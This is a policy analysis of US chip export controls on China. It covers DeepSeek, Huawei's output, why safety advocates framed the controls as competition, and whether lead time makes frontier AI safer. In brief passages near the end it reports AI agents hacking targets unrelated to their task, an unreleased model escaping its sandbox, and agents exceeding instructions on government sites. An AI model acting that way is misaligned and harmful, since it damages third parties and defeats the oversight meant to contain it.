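The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argued in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro disproves the charge, since Moonshot improved its model after those defences were in place. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but it doesn't rule distillation out, because Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or got round the defences. Ideas also spread through published research and staff who change jobs, and chip export controls stop neither.

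### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek became the best-known evidence against the controls in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors wondered whether developers needed so many chips. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built, used 2,048 H800s for about two months and cost $5.6 million.

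That figure excluded earlier experiments and the price of the chips. V3 was also no better than American models of the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives it a combined score of 94.1 on four benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at launch.

DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the first controls were badly designed than that chips don't matter. The 2022 rule let Nvidia sell China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around those connections very efficiently. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them too, on more and faster chips.

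DeepSeek's later experience fits the view that chips still matter. It tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By September 2026 it was planning a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish that DeepSeek would use those chips to train its best models.

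### Did the controls cause the shortage?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek conceded in its late-2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it.

Developers have some reason to exaggerate the effect of the controls, since they can blame a weak model on a lack of chips. Companies that sell Chinese chips have reason to play it down. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 is more persuasive because it concerns a specific weakness in the company's own product.

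The main rival explanation is that Chinese AI companies have less money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls. The effects of the controls and of lower revenue are hard to separate, though, because a company without enough chips has to turn customers away, as Moonshot did, and then has less revenue to spend on chips.

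The licence applications are the best evidence that Chinese demand exceeded supply. By May 2026, companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, which amount to considerably more compute than the country had at the end of 2025. Sellers may have inflated their requests, expecting them to be cut. But even if real demand was half as large, buyers were willing to pay for far more chips than they had.

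Since then Beijing has also contributed to the shortage by holding back most of the chips that BIS approved. The controls explain why Chinese companies had so few advanced chips at the start of 2026, but not fully why they still had so few at the end of the year.

The controls have probably held back Chinese models, but only modestly. Without them, Chinese developers would have had more and faster chips for training, experiments and serving customers, which would likely have improved their models. But their lag on general benchmarks was about three months in both October 2025 and December 2026, so the large difference in compute had not made them fall steadily further behind.

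### Do sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and the White House argue that selling chips to China can protect the American lead. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is potentially a sale that Huawei loses, which leaves Huawei less money for research. Sales also keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, CUDA. Developers who have written their programs for CUDA find it expensive to switch, and their complaints help Nvidia improve its products. If Washington blocks the sales, these developers have to use Huawei's less mature software, CANN, and help to fix it.

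Epoch credits the controls with slowing Huawei but also describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers expose faults in Huawei's CANN software, the company fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected when Nvidia hoped to sell China the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip. It argued that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and that Beijing will create customers for Chinese chipmakers anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls began.

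The two sides should therefore expect different things to happen:

| Event | Supporters of sales would expect | Critics would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington allows a better Nvidia chip | Chinese companies buy it and rely on it | Beijing limits purchases | Companies wanted the H200, but Beijing held most of the chips back |
| Nvidia loses most of the Chinese market | Huawei gains money and better software | Memory and manufacturing still limit Huawei | Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, but its output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
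| Countries outside China want more AI chips | Huawei supplies them | Huawei has few to spare | Huawei shelved its overseas sales |

Most of this evidence supports the critics. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported the decision on overseas sales in September 2026. That decision also weakens, at least for now, the argument that American restrictions on third countries would give those markets to Huawei.

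Supporters of selling chips to China can point to how the market changed after sales were blocked. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia when they could get it. In 2025, after Washington and then Beijing blocked most H20 sales, Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips and Nvidia's market share fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware. Forkast has since put that share at 8%. Beijing might have been less determined to replace American chips if Washington had never shown that it could cut them off.

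That may be true, but the argument applies to 2022, and allowing sales in 2026 could not restore the trust. Beijing now treats imports as a stopgap. It lets in some American chips to keep its AI companies competitive, but steers buyers towards domestic ones as these become available.

Sales also give China more computing power right away, which supporters of the dependence argument have to weigh against any later benefit. The chips BIS approved by May 2026 add up to about 980,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire estimated output for the year. Even if they had all arrived, they would hardly have reduced Huawei's production, because memory was limiting it and buyers already wanted more chips than it could make. The argument for sales could become stronger later in the decade if Huawei gets enough memory that demand limits its output instead. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease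 considerably by 2028.

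## Why did safety advocates argue for chip controls as competition with China?

Safety advocates, people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, were making the competition argument well before 2025. Researchers at a think tank set up with AI safety money had argued since at least 2020 that democracies should keep control of the most advanced chips. In 2025, the Trump administration withdrew most other federal measures on frontier AI, while chip bills kept winning votes from both parties. Chip controls became the advocates' best chance of federal action on frontier AI, and they argued for the controls almost entirely as a way to stay ahead of China.

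### The alliance before 2023

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It began funding AI safety in 2015, and in January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch CSET.

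Open Philanthropy was then wary of the competition argument. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) argued that national security officials often cared too much about being ahead, and that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much worse. Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would give officials better advice.

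CSET hired both safety people and China specialists. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and later ran the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, while William Hannas had analysed Chinese science for the CIA.

Chips interested both groups. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling China advanced chipmaking machines. They estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. China would then have to buy its best chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies.

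Khan and Flynn still wanted China to be able to buy chips for peaceful commercial use, because they thought a complete ban would create customers for Chinese chip factories. Nvidia makes much the same argument today. The 2022 controls went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed.

The claim that chip controls serve safety also predates the controls. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* argued that by controlling production, the United States and its allies could ensure that technologies built on advanced chips "are developed and deployed safely and ethically".

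Several of these researchers then went into government. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Matheny, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had left CSET for the Biden administration by 2021. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence. Chhabra became one of the main architects of the October 2022 controls. McGuire is the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals.

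CSET's alumni supplied much of the expertise behind the 2022 controls, but they were working for people who already wanted to compete with China. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it showed that American export law could reach chips made in Taiwan. President Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also had military reasons for the controls. Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Critics on the left concluded that effective altruists had written the policy. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, which overstates its role.

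Open Philanthropy also funded AI work at CNAS, the think tank that produced the best-known estimate of chip smuggling. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a grant of $5.1 million, and Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8.3 million.

Some people doubted the alliance from the start. In 2023, Toner and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overrated Chinese AI and that the United States could regulate AI at home without losing its lead.

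### What Washington withdrew in 2025

Opponents of AI regulation also used competition with China as an argument. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required reporting of the largest training runs. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

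In May the administration announced that it would drop the AI diffusion rule, including its security standards and its control on model weights. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, supported the moratorium and told a House committee that it would help American companies "compete against China". But the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, so appealing to competition with China was not enough to pass every measure.

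Chip controls were among the few AI measures on which Congress wanted to be stricter than the president. Khawam writes that Trump's H200 decision upended a long-standing bipartisan consensus. The Senate has unanimously passed the anti-smuggling Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

### Were chip controls all that survived?

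In late 2025, advocates for chip controls had almost no other binding federal rules on frontier AI left to defend, though they had much more left to defend in American AI policy as a whole.

| Measure | Status | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | In force, but looser for China since January 2026 | Few, because they mainly decide who gets chips |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Federal law since May 2025 | None specific to frontier models; it deals with intimate images published without consent |
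| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted by June 2026 | Transparency, auditing and protection for whistleblowers, depending on the state |
| Trump's order on reviewing new models | Signed shortly before 4 June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | House draft, June 2026 | Risk plans, outside audits and incident reports |
| Senate AI bill | Draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models |

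In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. States had done more. Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, co-sponsored a California law regulating AI developers, so safety groups had not given up on direct regulation.

The House draft shows that frontier safety had some support from both parties by 2026. Mollenkamp explains in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. Licensed auditors would check them twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

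In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The later Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By June 2026 the government had also used export law to restrict a finished model. Speakers on the podcast ChinaTalk discussed a letter that made it illegal for foreigners to use one of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States. The speakers had not seen the letter, and talks to resolve the matter were under way. Still, officials appear to have been willing to restrict a frontier model when they saw it as a national security problem.

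### How advocates argued for the controls

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has been one of the most active safety groups on chip bills. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. In September 2025 he and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote to Senate leaders in support of the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called the act an "America First pro-innovation, market-based approach". They argued that:

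- Chinese orders compete with American ones for the same memory and packaging lines.
- American start-ups and universities end up waiting behind larger buyers.
- Nvidia could not claim that chips were plentiful, because Jensen Huang had just told investors that the H100 and H200 were sold out.

The letter doesn't mention loss of human control, dangerous capabilities or safety tests. It also doesn't mention that one of its two signatories led a group concerned with AI safety.

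ARI made a similar case in a fact sheet it gave Republican members before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* describes the sheet. ARI cited Chinese admissions that China could not beat the United States in AI without better chips. It also answered the charge that the bill undermined the president, arguing that the bill would support Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

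National security groups used similar language. On the day of the vote, FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) presented the bill as a way for Congress to oversee exports of sensitive chips "to adversaries". *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips*, from the conservative campaign group Heritage Action, also backed the chip bills on national security grounds. In July, Senate leaders added three of those bills to the defence bill. Writing for ARI in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco welcomed this as protecting "America's competitive edge in AI".

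The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, used more military language. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares selling advanced chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It also discusses the surveillance of Uyghurs, chips in Russian weapons and the American lead in computing capacity, but does not discuss AI systems escaping human control.

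The Institute for Progress also cited the size of the American advantage in compute when it opposed selling China a weakened Blackwell chip. It is a weaker example of safety advocates changing their language, because its main aim is faster scientific and economic progress.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest version of the argument in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reasoned as follows:

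1. More compute makes models reliably better, and better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given ability.
2. Companies spend those savings on even better models, so total spending keeps rising.
3. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would need millions of chips.
4. American companies would have them. If China did too, there would be a "bipolar" world in which it might put more of its talent and money into military AI and take a commanding lead.
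5. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become permanent.

Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls were the only way to keep millions of chips from China. In his view, a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips did not mean the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop such small numbers.

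The danger Amodei describes in this essay is Chinese military dominance. He doesn't argue that a lead would give developers time to make AI safer, and he doesn't mention losing control of AI. In a footnote, he says he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised the choice he offered as all-powerful AI owned by Americans or all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

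### What the same people told other audiences

Most of these advocates did discuss safety when they were not arguing about chips.

| Advocate | On chip controls | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | American leadership and American buyers | States must be free to address AI harms; welcomed US–China talks on AI safety |
| Center for AI Safety | Chinese military power, human rights and smuggling | Organised a 2023 statement comparing extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
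| Dario Amodei | A lasting lead for democracies | Signed the 2023 statement; discussed DeepSeek's willingness to give information about bioweapons |
| Alliance for Secure AI | The chances of a deal between Trump and Congress | Praised the House draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control |

ARI's position on China was more varied than its lobbying for the chip bills suggests. It also publicised a poll that found Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI. Wanting an agreement is consistent with wanting a lead, but ARI argued only for the lead in its letter and, by Axios's description, in its fact sheet.

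In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a country trying to monopolise superintelligence would invite sabotage by its rivals. But two months earlier one of his co-authors, Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

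Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was more consistent. He objected to the House draft because it would override state laws, and said it fell short of protecting Americans from "the dangers of advanced AI". When Marketplace asked him about the chip bills in December 2026, he put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%.

### Did they believe it?

Some safety advocates clearly did argue for chip controls as a way to compete with China. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its chip supply chain to keep its lead, and he also called for safety testing of AI models. This was three months before Biden's AI order and more than a year before Republicans won the White House. In early January 2025, before Trump took office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger published an article supporting tighter controls. Pottinger, a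 China hawk, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

The leaders of Open Philanthropy expressed a similar view to readers who were not Republican lawmakers. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, is part of a series that makes the case for more philanthropy. It lists loss of control among the worst risks from AI, and also says it is "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI". The foundation's emphasis had changed since its warning in 2019, though a person can want an American lead and still fear a reckless race for one.

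Sincere belief explains why these people supported the controls, but it doesn't explain as well why groups that worried about loss of control didn't mention that risk when they asked Congress for votes.

### Was it a way to build a coalition?

Coalition tactics explain the omission better. ARI wrote its fact sheet for Republicans, connected the bill to Trump's agenda and found a conservative partner for its letter. On ARI's behalf, MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* also publicised a letter from former security officials. ARI was seeking Republican votes for a bill on sales to China, so it had little reason to open with a risk that Sacks and others in the administration dismissed.

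Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that adding the word China to a proposal gets it done. Mark Zuckerberg had invoked China before safety advocates did, warning the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

The evidence that safety advocates chose the China argument for tactical reasons is indirect, because lobbyists rarely publish such reasons. But it is hard to explain otherwise why the same organisations talked about families and communities when they defended state laws, about catastrophe when they discussed frontier models, and about China when they lobbied for chip bills.

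### Did funders and institutions push them towards it?

Open Philanthropy's money reached many of the people involved. It had committed about $102 million to CSET by August 2021. It also funded CNAS, the Center for AI Safety and the RAND Corporation, where Matheny became chief executive in 2022. It gave $2.9 million to start the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

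These links can make one group's evidence look like a wider consensus. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying page, for example, relies on the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in 2023 that CNAS was coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose researcher Erich Grunewald later co-wrote the estimate. The shared funding doesn't make the estimate wrong, but repeated citations of it are not independent confirmation.

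Little evidence suggests that the foundation dictated the competition argument. It funded organisations that disagreed with one another, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long attack on the idea of an AI race with China. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action made the same case for chip controls for their own reasons.

The institutions where safety advocates worked may also have subtly shaped their arguments. The money helped people who cared about AI risk get jobs in security think tanks and the White House, where their colleagues already worried about China. A proposal was more likely to succeed if it addressed that worry. People can come to believe an argument after years of making it at work, so it is hard to separate this influence from sincere belief.

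### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic gains more directly. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they are weaker rivals, and their cheap open models put less pressure on Anthropic's prices. Rules that favour American buyers could also give Anthropic more compute. Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls, later became the company's head of national security policy.

This interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument against independent evidence, but it can't fully explain his position. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei publicly compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company concerned only with raising money would probably have avoided antagonizing Nvidia.

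OpenAI has a similar interest in weaker Chinese rivals and used the competition argument for a wider range of policies. It mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, in support of requests such as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't predict which policies a company will use the argument to support.

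### The advocates who refused

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has also received Open Philanthropy money, rejects the competition argument. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI. If they are right, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds one first.

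MIRI nevertheless wants strict controls on chips. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. Governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including clusters in the United States. The AI diffusion rule would have let an ordinary foreign buyer import about 100 times that much computing power each year without a licence.

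PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, also wants a treaty, one that would pause training of the most powerful models worldwide. Its supporters have demonstrated outside AI companies' offices. It answers the objection that China would carry on by pointing out that the pause would apply there too, and that Beijing already regulates AI.

Some writers close to the safety movement objected to the race itself. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised a congressional commission for proposing a Manhattan Project for advanced AI on "threadbare evidence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

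These critics show that advocates could worry about extinction, and even want chips controlled, without arguing that America must win. But they were asking for an international treaty, which needs Beijing's agreement and would be harder to get if they described China as an enemy. A chip bill needs only Congress and the president, and many of the votes for it came from members who already saw China as an enemy.

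## Do chip controls make frontier AI safer?

Chip controls don't tell American companies how to train, test or release their models. OpenAI can buy as many chips as it can afford for a data centre in Texas, and BIS doesn't regulate how carefully it uses them. The controls therefore did nothing to prevent one of the best-known safety incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents hacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task.

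The government can intervene in a finished model without using chip controls. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. By that month officials had also used export law to bar foreigners from one of Anthropic's models, but that order restricted the model itself, not the chips it ran on.

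Any safety benefit from chip controls has to come indirectly. They might allow more time for safety work, reduce the number of developers who can build dangerous systems, or create tools for later safety rules.

### Lead time

The lead-time argument has four steps:

1. Chip controls lengthen the American lead over China.
2. A longer lead lets American developers slow down without China overtaking them.
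3. The developers will slow down, and will use the time to make their models safer.
4. The time they gain is long enough to matter.

Anthropic has argued strongly for the first step. In Senate testimony, the company's head of national security policy called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has also credited export controls with protecting democracies' lead in compute.

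The controls have probably lengthened the US lead, but only modestly, since that lead was about three months on general benchmarks in December 2026. They also leave other ways to catch up. In July, Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

Chips could matter more in future. Developers increasingly use AI models to help build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. If models end up doing most of the research, a developer with more chips can run more of them as researchers, and a lead in compute might turn into a faster-growing lead in models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this possibility as central to the debate over American technology controls. The small effect of the controls so far therefore may not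 predict their later effect.

### How much time would a lead buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), suggests a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human understanding or intervention. The proposed wait is specific enough to compare with the lead.

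If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a three-month lead and about half of a six-month one. The actual delay is harder to estimate. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, which might be only slightly worse, so each wait would set them back by less than 90 days. But the wait would apply to every much stronger model, so the delays would add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table compares their results with leads of 91 and 183 days.

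| Wait for each new model | Delay to superintelligence | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | 41% | 20% |
| 60 days | 126 days | 138% | 69% |

If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a 60-day wait would turn a three-month American lead into a lag of about five weeks. A six-month lead would shrink to about two months.

The AI Futures Project's estimate is similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

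The American lead may be longer than it looks on benchmarks, because the benchmarks leave out unreleased models. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei has noted that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A lead of that length would be long enough for a 60-day waiting period, but hardly for the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

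Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. He would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing while looking for ways to slow China down. Chip controls would be useful in that fallback plan but couldn't replace the agreement.

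### Has any developer slowed because it was ahead?

A lead helps safety only if somebody gives part of it up. American developers held back their work at least four times in 2026:

- In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.
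- In the summer, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.
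- In September, OpenAI paused training again. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
- In November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It said it was holding itself to a higher safety standard and that no incident had caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

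Neither company gave its lead over China as the reason. OpenAI was mostly reacting to things that had gone wrong, and would have had good reason to stop even if it had been behind.

A lead can still make caution easier, even if it isn't the motive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic's delay in November is the best example so far, because no incident forced it. But nobody can tell whether the company would still have delayed if Chinese models had been as capable as its own.

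Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This should make its models harder to steal, but it doesn't show that they will behave safely. The delay did little to hold back dangerous capabilities because other research continued. Lifland's model estimates that it held them back by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

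For most developers, the nearest rival is another American company. Parekh notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited 90 days on its own, OpenAI could overtake it, and chip controls would not prevent that. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times took as a sign of the pressure to keep up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He optimistically supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a decisive level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

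A law that bound every American developer would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, which would make the lead over China useful. Congress could require a wait of several weeks and still expect American models to stay ahead. The lead-time argument therefore depends on a domestic law that chip controls don't provide. Amodei wants such a law, but OpenAI hasn't asked for one. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that it names no government role and no means of enforcement.

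The White House has treated the US lead over China as a reason not to slow down. When reporters asked Trump about AI risks in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". If officials think that way, a longer lead won't produce more caution.

Safety advocates who use the competition argument also have trouble saying how much of the lead they would give up. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. That could work if tighter controls slowed China as much as new rules slowed American companies, but otherwise time spent on safety shortens the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Without an answer, nobody can tell how much of a six-month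 lead could be spent on safety.

### Fewer developers

Chip controls might also make AI safer by limiting how many groups can build dangerous systems. This could work even if American companies don't slow down. The argument depends on the assumptions that a dangerous frontier model takes more compute than most groups have, that chip controls stop some of those groups from getting enough, and that a catastrophe is less likely when fewer groups can build such a model.

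A made-up example shows how the numbers could work. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%.

If chip controls removed four of the ten, the chance would fall to

1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup> ≈ 11%.

But if the other six then became more reckless and each one's risk rose to 3.3%, the total risk would return to 18%. So the benefit depends on how the remaining developers behave. Weaker Chinese competition might let them be more careful, while a national effort to beat China might make them take more risks.

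The best-known case for limiting access to dangerous AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It warns that AI skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and it urges governments to keep AI that could serve as a weapon out of their hands. Alongside this policy of nonproliferation, the paper proposes that countries use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces, and that they deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

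The nonproliferation argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* supports tracking chips and keeping large numbers of them from terrorists and criminals. It is a weaker reason to restrict a whole country that already has several developers of near-frontier models. Restricting China fits better with the paper's goal of competitiveness, but it could undermine the deterrence the paper proposes. If Beijing concluded that Washington was withholding chips to gain lasting dominance, it would have a motive for sabotage under the paper's own reasoning. Bauschard raises the same worry when he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

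Supporters of controls could reply that refusing to sell chips is public, gradual and reversible, and so much less provocative than a secret project to build superintelligence. That distinction is fair, but it is harder to maintain if American officials believe that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes this belief as common among policymakers and think tanks in Washington.

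Open-weight models are a bigger practical problem, because people can download and run them without the chips needed to train them. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. With that gap, a criminal group could have a hacking ability about half a year after an American company developed it, without smuggling any chips. The delay is still useful, because it gives software companies time to find and fix the flaws that the new models expose.

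The controls may encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly, since publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it when its developer is short of chips. More compute might lead these developers to keep more models closed, making their best systems less widely available, but it would also help them train stronger ones.

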